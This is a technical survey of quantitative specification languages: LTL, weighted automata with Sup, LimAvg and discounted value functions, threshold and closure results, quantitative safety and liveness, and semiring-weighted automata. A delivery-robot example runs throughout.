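# Quantitative temporal logics and weighted automata: specifications that grade behaviour instead of passing or failing it

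## Verdicts, scores and the ground between them

A formal specification states what a system should do in a language with exact rules, so that a program can check a design against it or construct a design from it. In classical specification languages, a run of the system either meets the specification or fails it. Engineers who train systems by trial and error instead use a reward function, which gives each step a score, and add up the scores. Quantitative specification languages lie between the two. They still use formulas or automata, but they give each run a value on a scale, often from 0 to 1.

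The demand for such a scale came from within the field of verification. In *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009) pointed out that even when a specification requires a response to every request, an engineer may prefer a system that responds quickly and sends no needless responses. In *Formally Reasoning About Quality*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) described the change as a move from asking whether a system satisfies its specification to asking how well it does so. Both works mostly concern correct systems. Henzinger (2013), in *Quantitative reactive modeling and verification*, applied the point to incorrect ones, since one faulty program may misbehave less often or less severely than another.

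### A robot, its trajectories and LTL

A delivery robot in an office building must answer every request, keep out of a closed corridor and keep its battery charged. Time runs in steps, and the state of the robot and the building at each step includes the robot's position, its charge and any call button that someone has just pressed. The sequence of states is a trajectory. Most of the information in a state is irrelevant to the three requirements, so a labelling function maps each state to the set of basic propositions that are true there. Four are enough here: *request*, *answer*, *corridor* and *empty* (the battery is flat). Labelling every state turns the trajectory into a sequence of sets, such as {request}, {}, {answer}, {}. In automata theory, this sequence is a word and each set in it is a letter.

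Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, is a language for properties of such words. It has the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), plus operators that refer to time. Whether a formula holds depends on the word and on a step i in it:

- X φ ("next") holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i up to, but not including, j.
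- F φ ("eventually") holds at step i if φ holds at some step j ≥ i. It abbreviates true U φ.
- G φ ("always") holds at step i if φ holds at every step j ≥ i. It is the same as ¬F¬φ.

A word satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first step. The robot's three requirements become G(request → F answer), G ¬corridor and G ¬empty, and joining them with "and" gives the whole job. F sets no deadline. If the building manager wants an answer within three steps, the formula is

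G(request → (answer ∨ X answer ∨ XX answer ∨ XXX answer)).

Some violations can be detected after finitely many steps, but others cannot. A single step in the corridor violates G ¬corridor, whatever follows. A finite beginning that guarantees a violation in this way is called a *bad prefix*. The deadline formula also has bad prefixes. G(request → F answer) has none, because however long a request has waited, the answer could still come. A safety formula is one whose every violation has a bad prefix.

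LTL originally described infinite words. A variant called LTLf describes finite words, so it can specify tasks that end. In LTLf, X φ requires that a next step exists, and U requires its goal to occur before the word ends. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith, 2018) uses LTLf for programs that should terminate. LTLf also suits reinforcement learning, where training usually runs in finite episodes.

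### The same requirement as an automaton

Algorithms usually first translate a formula into a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state as it reads the letters of a word. Five states are enough for the deadline formula: *idle*, three waiting states, and *failed*, which the machine can never leave. The waiting states record how many steps the oldest open request has gone without an answer, counting the step of the request itself. An answer returns the machine from any waiting state to idle, and a fourth step without an answer sends it to failed.

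An automaton accepts a finite word if its run ends in an accepting state. An infinite run has no end, so acceptance has to depend on which states recur. Under Büchi acceptance, named after the logician J. Richard Büchi, a run is accepting if it visits some accepting state infinitely often. Two states are then enough to capture G(request → F answer): "nothing open", which is accepting, and "something open", which is not. If a robot never answers a request, the automaton stays in "something open" from then on and rejects the run.

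The automata so far are deterministic, so each word has exactly one run. A nondeterministic automaton may have several runs on a word, and it accepts if at least one of them is accepting. The difference matters for a requirement such as FG ¬corridor, "from some point on, never in the corridor again". A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can recognise this property by guessing the moment after the last visit, but no deterministic Büchi automaton can. A deterministic automaton can recognise it with parity acceptance, which numbers the transitions and accepts a run if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. A single state is enough for FG ¬corridor, with a transition numbered 3 if the letter contains *corridor* and 2 if it does not. If there are infinitely many visits, 3 is the largest number that occurs infinitely often, so the automaton rejects.

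Nondeterministic Büchi automata and deterministic parity automata recognise the same sets of infinite words, the ω-regular languages (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023, *Games on Graphs*). Every LTL formula defines an ω-regular language, but some ω-regular languages cannot be defined in LTL. For example, no LTL formula over *request* alone expresses the ω-regular property "a request arrives at every even-numbered step, and may or may not arrive at odd-numbered steps".

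Model checking tests whether a finite model of the robot satisfies a formula. One builds an automaton for the *negation* of the formula, intersects it with the model, and checks whether any word is left. Any remaining word describes a specific behaviour of the model that violates the formula. *Automata, Games, and Verification* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Salzmann, 2015) works through an example with two processes that must never be in a critical region together. Much of the appeal of temporal logic comes from this procedure.

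Four terms from complexity theory describe how hard such questions are. A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm halts with the right answer on every input. It is in *NP* if every yes-answer has a short certificate that a machine can check in polynomial time, and in *coNP* if every no-answer has such a certificate. It is in *PSPACE* if an algorithm can solve it using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, which means it is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE.

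### Rewards, opponents and memory

Model checking takes the robot's behaviour as given. Choosing the behaviour requires a model of what the robot can do and how the building responds.

A Markov decision process (MDP) treats the building as chance. It consists of states, actions, and for each state and action a probability distribution over next states. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. The return of a trajectory is

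r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that arrives five steps from now adds about 5.9. Reinforcement learning looks for a strategy (its own literature writes "policy") with the highest expected return. A formula can take the place of the reward, and the usual aim is then to maximise the probability that the trajectory satisfies it. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning from LTL specifications, defines the optimal policy in this way.

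In the standard definition, a reward depends only on the current step, whereas a formula such as "answered within three steps" depends on what happened earlier. *Do It for HER* (2026), a work on temporal-logic rewards, notes that classical learning methods do not apply directly to rewards that depend on history. Running the automaton alongside the MDP and counting its state as part of the robot's state solves this, because being in the third waiting state is then a fact about the present. Reward machines, which are automata that emit a reward as they read, use the same idea.

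In the second model, the building is the robot's opponent in a two-player game on a graph. Each vertex belongs to either the robot or its environment, and the owner of the current vertex chooses the next edge. A Boolean condition divides the infinite plays into those the robot wins and those it loses, while a quantitative condition gives each play a number that the robot tries to maximise and the environment tries to minimise. Asking whether the robot can guarantee at least x turns the quantitative game into a Boolean one, and most results about graded specifications take the form of this threshold question.

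The two models can give very different results. If a visitor blocks the mail-room door one time in a hundred, the robot in an MDP plans for a small loss. In the game, the visitor may block the door forever, so no strategy guarantees an answer unless the specification rules out such behaviour. Synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a formula, normally uses the game and takes far more computation than checking. Deciding whether a winning strategy exists for an LTL formula takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

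A strategy may use the whole history of play, and its memory is the part of that history it has to retain. Suppose the robot stands at a junction, with the charger to the left and the mail room to the right, and must visit both infinitely often. A rule based only on the current position always turns the robot the same way, so it fails. One bit recording the robot's last turn is enough. In a parity game, by contrast, whichever side can win can do so without memory, as Bertrand and colleagues prove. So once the automaton for an LTL formula is built into the graph, the only memory the robot needs is the automaton's state.

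### Two robots that both fail

Suppose the robot receives 100 requests in a shift, one every ten steps. On one trajectory it answers 99 requests within two steps and one after five, and on another it answers every request after five steps. The formula "always answer within three steps" is false on both, so it gives no ground for preferring either. Dropping the deadline does not help, since G(request → F answer) is true on both.

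A weaker LTL formula could allow at most one late answer. If *late* abbreviates "a request arrives and no answer comes within three steps", the formula is G(late → XG ¬late). It separates the two trajectories, but a robot with two late answers and a robot with a hundred both violate it. Each further threshold needs its own formula.

Using the probability of meeting every deadline does not solve the problem either. Suppose one strategy is late on each request with probability 1 in 100, independently, while another is always late. The first strategy's chance of a perfect record is about 37% over 100 requests and about 0.004% over 1,000. Over an endless run it is zero, the same as for the strategy that is always late. A learner that maximises the probability of satisfying the deadline formula for ever therefore ranks the two strategies equally.

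The problem is also practical, because a learner improves by comparing attempts. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, observe that Boolean verdicts produce sparse rewards, since feedback often arrives only once the whole formula is satisfied. In their construction, a monitor for a safety formula gives a fixed reward, zero or negative, from the first violation to the end of the episode. If the delivery robot answered the first request of the day late, it would get no credit for the 99 punctual answers, whereas the same delay at the end of the shift would have almost no effect on its reward.

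A hand-written reward can rank the two trajectories. If it gives +1 for an answer on time, −1 for a late one, −5 for each step in the closed corridor and −20 for a flat battery, then without discounting the first trajectory scores 98 and the second −100. But if a one-step shortcut through the corridor would make three late answers punctual, the robot gains 6 points and loses 5 by taking it, so the best strategy takes the shortcut. The manager wanted the robot never to enter the corridor, and the reward values don't express that rule. They don't include the three-step limit either, which is in the code that decides whether an answer counts as "on time".

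Many reinforcement learning researchers accept the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be thought of as the maximisation of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the field's dogmas. Even if the hypothesis is true and a suitable reward exists, the manager may not be able to write it, and a colleague may not be able to recover the three requirements from it a year later.

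### Two tests for a graded language

A language that claims the ground between formula and reward therefore has to pass two tests.

One question about a graded specification language is whether it keeps the structure of logic. The value of a whole specification should follow from the values of its parts, a reader should be able to tell what each part demands, and algorithms should be able to answer important questions, such as whether a robot can guarantee a value of 0.8. Henzinger similarly lists composition, refinement between more and less detailed models, execution, model checking and synthesis as things a quantitative theory ought to preserve. He judged that earlier quantitative readings of requirements often lost compositionality. Almagor and colleagues avoided translating their graded logics into weighted automata, the obvious graded counterpart of Büchi automata, because many questions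 about weighted automata are undecidable.

The other test is whether the language expresses tradeoffs as its user means them. Even a pass-or-fail specification can fail this test. Camacho and colleagues specify a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean two rooms but never vacuum the room where the cat is. To make the task possible, they assume that the cat will at some point be out of each room, and write the specification as "if the assumption holds, the robot does its job". Under LTLf, the robot can satisfy this by stopping after one step. The cat has then been in only one room and has not left it, so the assumption is false and the implication is true. The formula is well formed and an algorithm can solve it, but the solution can leave the rooms dirty.

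Grades leave more room for such mismatches because the user has to rank all the outcomes correctly, not just separate good from bad. The same authors describe a home robot that should do the laundry, wash the dishes and cook dinner before its battery dies, with dinner mattering most and the dishes next. The owner should decide whether clean laundry and clean dishes together make up for a missing dinner, but a formula that adds up three weights already fixes the answer. The manager of the delivery robot might gladly accept one late answer in exchange for a fuller battery, but refuse a trip down the closed corridor whatever the benefit. A language that passes the second test can express both preferences, and its numbers rank the robot's trajectories as the manager would.

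## Value functions: turning an infinite run into one number

The most direct way to grade a run is to put a number on each of the automaton's transitions. An infinite run produces an infinite sequence of these numbers, and a value function turns that sequence into a single number. Five value functions dominate the literature. They differ in how they rank the same trajectories and in which specifications they can express.

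### Weighted automata on infinite words

*Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2010) defines a quantitative language as a function L that assigns a real number L(w) to every word w. An ordinary language is the special case in which the only values are 0 and 1.

A weighted automaton is a finite automaton with a rational number, the weight, on each transition. Every state has at least one transition for every letter, so no run gets stuck. A run on an infinite word w passes through weights v₀, v₁, v₂, …, and a value function Val maps this sequence to a real number. The value of the word is

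L(w) = sup { Val(v₀v₁v₂…) : some run on w has the weights v₀v₁v₂… },

where sup, the supremum, is the least upper bound (the maximum, if there is one). In other words, a nondeterministic automaton gives a word the value of its best run. If accepting runs are worth 1 and all others 0, this is the usual Boolean rule for acceptance. Boker, in *Quantitative vs. Weighted Automata*, calls these machines "quantitative automata" and keeps the word "weighted" for a family that may combine runs in other ways, for instance by adding their values. Most papers use the two words interchangeably.

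The five value functions are:

- Sup(v) = sup { vₙ : n ≥ 0 }, the largest weight that ever occurs.
- LimSup(v) = lim_{n→∞} sup { vᵢ : i ≥ n }, the largest weight that occurs infinitely often.
- LimInf(v) = lim_{n→∞} inf { vᵢ : i ≥ n }, the smallest weight that occurs infinitely often.
- LimAvg(v) = lim inf_{n→∞} (v₀ + … + vₙ₋₁)/n, the long-run average, also known as mean payoff.
- Disc_λ(v) = v₀ + λv₁ + λ²v₂ + …, the discounted sum, with discount factor λ.

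Sup can model peak power consumption. LimAvg gives the long-run failure rate if failures have weight 1 and everything else has weight 0, while a discounted sum makes early failures matter more than late ones. With weights 0 and 1, LimSup is Büchi acceptance and LimInf is co-Büchi acceptance, which requires a run to eventually take only accepting transitions.

LimAvg uses "lim inf" because the running averages need not converge. The lim inf is the lowest value that the averages approach again and again. Replacing it with "lim sup" gives the highest such value, called the upper limit average.

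### One sequence, five values

Let *a* stand for a step at which the delivery robot answers a request and *b* for a step at which it does not. A one-state automaton puts weight 1 on *a* and 0 on *b*. Suppose the robot alternates between busy and idle spells, each twice as long as the one before, so that the weights are

1, 00, 1111, 00000000, …

After each busy spell the running average is 1, 5/7, 21/31, 85/127, …, which tends to 2/3. After each idle spell it is exactly 1/3 (1/3, 5/15, 21/63, …). The average therefore never converges, because it keeps moving between 1/3 and about 2/3.

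| Value function | Value here | What makes no difference to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sup | 1 | Everything after the first answer |
| LimSup | 1 | Any finite beginning, and how rare the answers become |
| LimInf | 0 | Any finite beginning, and how rare the idle steps become |
| LimAvg (lower) | 1/3 | Any finite beginning, and events whose share of all steps tends to zero |
| Upper limit average | 2/3 | The same |
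| Disc with λ = 0.9 | about 5.20 out of 10 | Almost everything after the first few dozen steps |

If the robot starts with an idle spell instead, both limit averages stay the same, but the discounted sum drops to about 4.80. A robot that answers nothing for its first million steps and then answers at every step has a limit average of 1 but a discounted sum of practically 0. Neither function alone is enough for a manager who cares about both the first day and the tenth year.

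The lower average is the cautious choice when maximising a value. A lower average of 1/3 means that the running average eventually stays above any given level below 1/3, whereas an upper average of 2/3 only means that it comes arbitrarily close to 2/3 infinitely often.

The two averages agree on every lasso word, which is a finite beginning followed by one block repeated forever, so testing a specification only on lasso words can be misleading. Chatterjee and colleagues give an automaton that chooses at its first step whether to assign weight 2 to every *a* or to every *b*. In any lasso word, one of the two letters makes up at least half of the steps in the long run, so the best run has a value of at least 1. In the robot's sequence, both letters have a lower average of 1/3, so the best run has a value of only 2/3. The statement "every word has a value of at least 1" is therefore false, but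 no lasso word refutes it. In Boolean model checking with ω-regular languages, a false statement of this kind always has a lasso counterexample.

The choice of value function can also determine whether a design meets its specification. Chatterjee and colleagues compare an energy limit for a motor with a more detailed design. Suppose the limit allows 10 units for switching on and 4 for switching off, while the design uses 10 for each. Under Sup the design complies, because any word that switches the motor on has a limit of 10. Under LimAvg it fails, because on the word that alternates between on and off, the limit averages 7 per step and the design averages 10.

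### Which automata can replace which

One class of automata reduces to another if, for every automaton in the first, some automaton in the second assigns the same value to every word. *Quantitative Languages* determines which of the classes above reduce to which others. In the results below, "det." means deterministic and "nondet." means nondeterministic.

| Class | Does nondeterminism add power? | Reduces to | Does not reduce to |
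|---|---|---|---|
| Sup | No | LimInf, det. LimSup, det. LimAvg | Disc |
| LimInf | No | Nondet. LimSup, nondet. LimAvg | Sup, det. LimSup, det. LimAvg, Disc |
| LimSup | Yes | No other value function | Sup, LimInf, LimAvg, Disc |
| LimAvg | Yes | No other value function | Sup, LimInf, LimSup, Disc |
| Disc | Yes, for example at every rational λ between 1/2 and 1 | No other value function | Sup, LimInf, LimSup, LimAvg |
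| Co-Büchi | No | LimInf, nondet. LimSup, nondet. LimAvg | Det. LimSup, det. LimAvg, Disc |
| Büchi | Yes | LimSup (det. to det., nondet. to nondet.) | LimInf, LimAvg, Disc |

The positive results come from simple constructions. A Sup-automaton can store in its state the largest weight seen so far and emit that number at every step. The emitted weights eventually stop changing, so LimInf, LimSup and LimAvg all return the largest weight in the run.

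The most important negative result for specifications is that no LimAvg-automaton, even a nondeterministic one, recognises the Büchi condition "the robot answers infinitely often". This is one of the most basic requirements LTL can express, and a two-state Büchi automaton recognises it. The proof uses the automaton's cycles and words in which the answers become ever rarer.

Suppose a LimAvg-automaton with n states gives the value 1 to every word with infinitely many *a*'s and 0 to every other word. Let β be the largest absolute value of its weights.

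1. Take any cycle that the automaton can reach and then go round while reading only *b*'s. Its weights add up to at most 0. Otherwise some word leads to the cycle and continues with *b* for ever, and the run that stays on the cycle has a positive average. But that word has only finitely many *a*'s, so its value should be 0.
2. Now take the word that repeats the block bʲa for ever, where bʲ means j *b*'s in a row, and consider any run on it. Within one stretch of *b*'s, cut a cycle out of the path whenever a state repeats. By step 1 the removed cycles contribute at most 0. Fewer than n transitions are left, and they contribute at most nβ. The final *a* contributes at most β.
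3. Each block of j + 1 steps therefore adds at most (n + 1)β, so no run has an average above (n + 1)β/(j + 1). For large j this is below 1. But the word has infinitely many *a*'s, so its value should be 1, which is a contradiction.

With ten states and weights between −5 and 5, one answer every 56 steps is rare enough. The argument also rules out automata that use values other than 0 and 1, as long as some gap separates the values of good words from those of bad ones. So no choice of weights can express "answers infinitely often" as a long-run average, which is one reason for games that combine a Boolean requirement with a mean payoff.

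A LimAvg-automaton can express co-Büchi conditions, but only if it is nondeterministic. Here *a* is a step in the closed corridor, *b* is a step outside it, and the requirement is again FG ¬corridor. A nondeterministic automaton can guess when the last visit has ended, just as a Büchi automaton does, with weight 0 on each step before the guess and 1 on each step after it. If another visit follows, it moves to a state where every later step has weight 0. A deterministic automaton can't guess, so all its cycles on *b* must average at least 1. It therefore gives values close to 1 to words with infinitely many but very rare corridor visits, which should get 0.

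Discounted sums can express neither condition. If two words agree on their first n steps, their values differ by at most a constant times λⁿ. Under the Büchi condition, a word with i *b*'s followed by *a* forever should have value 1 for every i, while *b* forever should have value 0. These two words agree on their first i steps, so a discounted sum would make their values arbitrarily close as i grows. The same example shows that even Sup does not reduce to Disc.

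In the other direction, a LimAvg-automaton cannot express a discounted sum of *a*'s. That sum is different for every word of the form aʲ followed by *b* forever. Because the automaton has finitely many states, two different values of j must lead to the same set of possible states. LimAvg then gives both words the same value, because it does not depend on any finite beginning of the run.

### Words above a threshold

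A threshold η turns a graded specification back into a Boolean one by keeping only the words w with L(w) ≥ η. For Sup, LimSup and LimInf, these words always form an ω-regular language, so the standard algorithms for Büchi automata apply. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger show in *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (2010) that for LimAvg and Disc the language can fail to be ω-regular, even with a one-state deterministic automaton.

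For LimAvg, an example is the automaton that counts *a*'s, with threshold 1. A word reaches this threshold exactly when its share of *b*'s tends to zero. Their proof shows that the language of these words is too high in the Borel hierarchy, a classification of sets of infinite words by complexity, to be ω-regular. There is also a more elementary argument. If the language were ω-regular, its subset of words with infinitely many *b*'s would be too. That subset is not empty, since the *b*'s can become ever rarer, so it would contain a lasso word, as every non-empty ω-regular language does. But a lasso word with infinitely many *b*'s has a *b* in its repeated block, so its average is below 1.

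For Disc, consider the discounted sum of *a*'s with λ = 2/3 and threshold 1. After n letters, let rₙ be the amount the rest of the word must contribute for the total to equal 1, with discounting restarted at the next letter. At the start r₀ = 1. Reading *b* changes r to (3/2)r, and reading *a* changes it to (3/2)(r − 1). We can build a word by choosing *a* whenever r is greater than 1 and *b* otherwise. The values of r begin 1, 3/2, 3/4, 9/8, 3/16, 9/32. They stay between 0 and 3, so the word's total is exactly 1. Each rₙ is an odd integer divided by 2ⁿ, so no value repeats.

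An automaton that recognised the threshold language would have to distinguish all these values. If r is smaller after one prefix than after another, a continuation that contributes exactly the smaller amount reaches the threshold after the first prefix but not after the second. A finite automaton has only finitely many sets of possible states, so two of the prefixes must lead to the same set, and the automaton cannot distinguish them. The published proof covers every rational λ between 1/2 and 1.

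The set of words with values above a threshold η is regular again when η is *isolated*, meaning that for some ε > 0 no word has a value within ε of η. With a discounted sum, the weights after some step n change the total by less than ε, so the first n steps determine whether the word's value is above or below η. A finite automaton can list all the possible beginnings of that length. In a deterministic LimAvg-automaton, every run eventually stays in one part of the graph where every state can reach every other. The possible averages in that part fill the interval from the smallest cycle average to the largest. An isolated threshold lies outside all these intervals, so the part where a run ends up determines whether its value is above or below η. The paper leaves the nondeterministic LimAvg case open.

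Isolation also protects against small errors in the weights. If every weight changes by at most ε, a limit average changes by at most ε and a discounted sum by at most ε/(1 − λ), so a small enough error moves no word across an isolated threshold. Without isolation, even a tiny error can change which words meet the threshold. In the example with threshold 1, raising the weight of *a* from 1 to 1.001 admits words in which *b*'s keep a small but constant share. Interesting thresholds are often not isolated. The share of steps with an answer can be any number from 0 to 1, so no threshold in that range, such as 0.99, is isolated.

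### Combining specifications

Someone who has written two graded specifications will want to combine them. The natural counterparts of "or", "and" and "not" are max(L₁, L₂), min(L₁, L₂) and 1 − L. A sum L₁ + L₂ has no Boolean counterpart, but it is the obvious way to add up costs. A class is closed under an operation if the result always has an automaton in the same class. The *Expressiveness and Closure Properties* results for infinite words are these:

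| Class | max | min | 1 − L | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sup, LimInf | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Det. LimSup | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nondet. LimSup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Det. LimAvg | No | No | No | No |
| Nondet. LimAvg | Yes | No | No | No |
| Det. Disc | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nondet. Disc | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A nondeterministic automaton can compute the maximum of two automata's values by choosing one of them at the start. The minimum is harder, and for averages it is impossible. Let *a* mean a step spent on mail and *b* a step spent on cleaning, and suppose some LimAvg-automaton returned the lower of the two shares of steps. If one of its cycles on *a* alone had a positive total, a robot that ended up doing nothing but mail would get a positive value instead of 0, and the same goes for *b*. So all these cycles total at most 0. But then a robot that alternates between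 long equal blocks of mail and cleaning gets a value close to 0, when it should get 1/2. This is a problem for specifications, because someone who doesn't want one task to make up for the other would naturally write "as good as the worse of the two".

Running two automata side by side and adding their weights does not always give the sum of their lower averages. In the sequence with doubling spells, the lower averages for *a* and *b* are each 1/3, so their sum is 2/3, but the added weights equal 1 at every step and so average 1. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that no other construction works either. By contrast, complementing a deterministic discounted sum requires only replacing each weight v with 1 − λ − v, which makes the new total 1 minus the old one.

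For LimAvg, an automaton with rational weights between 0 and 1 can be replaced by one that uses only the weights 0 and 1. The new automaton keeps a running sum of the original weights in its state. Whenever the sum reaches 1, it emits a 1 and subtracts 1 from the sum; otherwise it emits a 0. A constant weight of 2/5 becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, repeated. The two automata's total weights always differ by less than 1, so their averages agree in the limit.

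Under discounting, moving a weight to a later step changes the value. Suppose λ = 0.9, *a* has weight 0.95 and *b* has weight 0. A single *a* followed by *b*'s is worth 0.95, so an automaton with weights 0 and 1 cannot assign 1 to a first *a*. Its value for a run with *a* at every step is then at most 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, but the correct value is 9.5.

### What a finite observation can rule out

Anyone watching the robot sees only a finite beginning of its run. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) extends the idea of a bad prefix to graded values, and *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) extends this work to weighted automata.

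A quantitative property is *safe* if every false claim that a word's value is at least v has a finite prefix that refutes it. It is *co-safe* if the same holds for false claims that the value is at most v. The shortest response time on a run is safe because, after one quick response, it can never be longer than that response took. The longest response time is co-safe. A property is *live* if every word whose value is below the top value has some false "at least v" claim that no finite prefix refutes.

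Discounted sums are both safe and co-safe. Boker and colleagues prove that, on an ordered numerical scale, having both properties is equivalent to discounting in a general sense, meaning that the range of values still possible shrinks to a point as the prefix grows. With weights 0 and 1 and λ = 0.9, the first fifty steps fix the final value to within about 0.05. By contrast, the limit average of the one-state answer-counting automaton can still take any value from 0 to 1 after any finite observation, so monitoring can never narrow down the value.

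Many specifications fall in between. Suppose the robot can break down irreparably, and a breakdown sets its long-run average to 0. The *safety closure* of a property is the best value still attainable, followed along the word:

SafetyCl(L)(w) = inf over prefixes u of w of ( sup over continuations w′ of L(uw′) ).

For this robot, the safety part is 1 until a breakdown and 0 afterwards, and a monitor can track it. The remaining part, which is live, is what the average would be if breakdowns did not matter. The property's value is the smaller of the two. Boker and colleagues show that every quantitative property splits this way, and that an algorithm can construct both parts in polynomial time for all the common weighted automata.

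Algorithms can also decide whether a given automaton is safe or live. Checking safety means comparing an automaton with its safety closure, which looks like an equivalence problem, and no algorithm decides equivalence for nondeterministic limit-average automata. Boker and colleagues avoid that problem by checking only whether an automaton gives every word the same value, which takes polynomial memory. The full safety check for limit averages takes at most exponential memory.

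Most of these procedures now exist as software. *QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents the first tool for analysing such automata. The tool handles Inf (the smallest weight that ever occurs), Sup, LimInf, LimSup and both limit averages, but not discounted sums. It can check safety and liveness, split an automaton into its safety and liveness parts, and monitor a running system. *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (2025) describes how the tool reduces these questions to one another. For limit averages, for example, it reduces the safety check to a question about constant values, and then to whether every word reaches a threshold in a LimInf-automaton.

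A single automaton cannot compute average response time. It has finitely many weights, so the values of all its words lie within fixed bounds, but the average wait for an answer can be arbitrarily long. Nested automata remove this limit by letting a main automaton start a helper at each request and average the numbers that the helpers return. *Extending QuAK with Nested Quantitative Automata* (2026) adds nested automata to the QuAK tool.

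## Semirings as a common frame for weighted automata and reward machines

The automata of the previous section give a word the value of its best run, but some questions require combining runs differently. For example, the probability that the robot completes a delivery is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes that complete it. Semirings make the rule for combining runs a parameter.

A semiring is a set of values with two operations. The operation ⊙ combines the weights along one run, and ⊕ combines alternative runs. They obey four laws:

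- ⊕ is associative and commutative, and it has a neutral element **0**, so x ⊕ **0** = x.
- ⊙ is associative, and it has a neutral element **1**.
- ⊙ distributes over ⊕ from both sides: x ⊙ (y ⊕ z) = (x ⊙ y) ⊕ (x ⊙ z), and (y ⊕ z) ⊙ x = (y ⊙ x) ⊕ (z ⊙ x).
- x ⊙ **0** = **0** ⊙ x = **0**. A missing transition has weight **0**, so this law cancels every run that would need it.

Ferreira, Batz and Silva (2026), in *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata*, describe an automaton with n states by a row vector ι of initial weights, a column vector λ of final weights, and an n × n matrix δᵃ for each letter a. The entry of δᵃ in row p and column q is the weight of moving from p to q on a. The value of a finite word a₁a₂…aₖ is the matrix product

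ι × δ^{a₁} × δ^{a₂} × … × δ^{aₖ} × λ,

with ⊕ in place of addition and ⊙ in place of multiplication. Written out, this is the ⊙-product of the weights along each run, combined over all runs by ⊕.

### One robot, four questions

Suppose the delivery robot has three states: *base*, *ramp* and *hall*. On the letter *t* (take a parcel) it leaves the base by the ramp, with weight 2, or by the hall, with weight 4. On the letter *d* (deliver and return) it goes back to the base, with weight 3 from the ramp and 5 from the hall. It starts and ends at the base, so ι = (**1**, **0**, **0**), and λ has the same entries in a column.

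For the word *td*, the product ι × δᵗ is (**0**, 2, 4), which gives the combined weight of reaching each state. Multiplying by δᵈ and λ gives

(2 ⊙ 3) ⊕ (4 ⊙ 5).

| Semiring | ⊕ and ⊙ | **0** and **1** | Value of *td* | Value of *tdtd* | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | or, and | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | Is it possible? |
| Min-plus (tropical) | min, + | ∞ and 0 | min(5, 9) = 5 | 10 | What is the cheapest way? |
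| Max-min (bottleneck) | max, min | −∞ and ∞ | max(2, 4) = 4 | 4 | What is the best bottleneck? |
| Real numbers | +, × | 0 and 1 | 6 + 20 = 26 | 676 | What is the total weight? |

In the Boolean row, every existing transition has weight 1. The other rows all use the same weights, but with different meanings. In the min-plus row they could be minutes, and in the max-min row the load in kilograms that each stretch can bear. The ramp is then the faster route, and the hall can take the heavier parcel. In the last row the weights could count parallel lanes, which gives 26 ways to make one delivery. If they were probabilities, the same sum would give the total probability of the word. *Reliability-Aware Z-Grammars and Z-Automata over a Credible-Grade Semiring* (2026) makes a similar switch, evaluating one set of weights first with max and multiplication and then with min and addition.

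The distributive law keeps the computation small. A word with 20 deliveries has 2²⁰ runs, more than a million, but the matrix product stores only three values at a time. When two runs meet at the base, the law allows one combined value to replace both. In the min-plus semiring, this means discarding the slower run.

A common frame also lets one algorithm work for many kinds of weight. Ferreira and colleagues' algorithm infers an unknown automaton from the values of sample words by solving equations over whichever semiring the user supplies. If the algorithm halts, it returns an automaton with the fewest possible states, and it always halts when the semiring is finite.

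### Expressions and logics with weights

By Kleene's theorem, finite automata recognise exactly the languages that regular expressions describe. *Weighted Tree Automata* (2022) recounts that Marcel-Paul Schützenberger extended the theorem to weights in 1961. By the resulting Kleene–Schützenberger theorem, weighted automata over a semiring compute exactly the functions that can be built from weighted letters by sum, product and iteration. The sum of two functions combines their values with ⊕. Their product cuts the word in two in every possible way, applies ⊙ to the values of the two parts, and combines the results with ⊕. Iteration allows any number of repetitions.

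The robot's automaton corresponds to the expression (2*t*·3*d* + 4*t*·5*d*)\*, in which the two summands are the two routes. The values of the parts determine the value of the whole expression, as the first test for a graded language requires.

Logical formulas can replace weighted rational expressions. *Aperiodic Weighted Automata and Weighted First-Order Logic* (2019) cites a weighted monadic second-order logic with the same expressive power as weighted automata. This logic quantifies over positions in a word and over sets of positions. In *Weighted Linear Dynamic Logic* (2016), Droste and Rahonis prove a similar equivalence between weighted rational expressions and a temporal logic that contains regular expressions.

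### Averages and discounts

Averages do not fit this frame because averaging two numbers at a time is not associative. For the weights 0, 0, 1, working from the left gives 1/2 and working from the right gives 1/4, while the true average is 1/3. On a finite word, however, all runs have the same length, so an automaton over max and addition can compute the largest total, and dividing that total by the length gives the largest average.

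An infinite word has no end at which to divide the sum of its weights by its length. In a semiring, ⊙ would have to combine the first weight with the value of the rest of the word. But a limit average does not depend on the first weight, so ⊙ would have to leave the value of the rest unchanged. The same holds for every later weight, so multiplying step by step could never produce the average.

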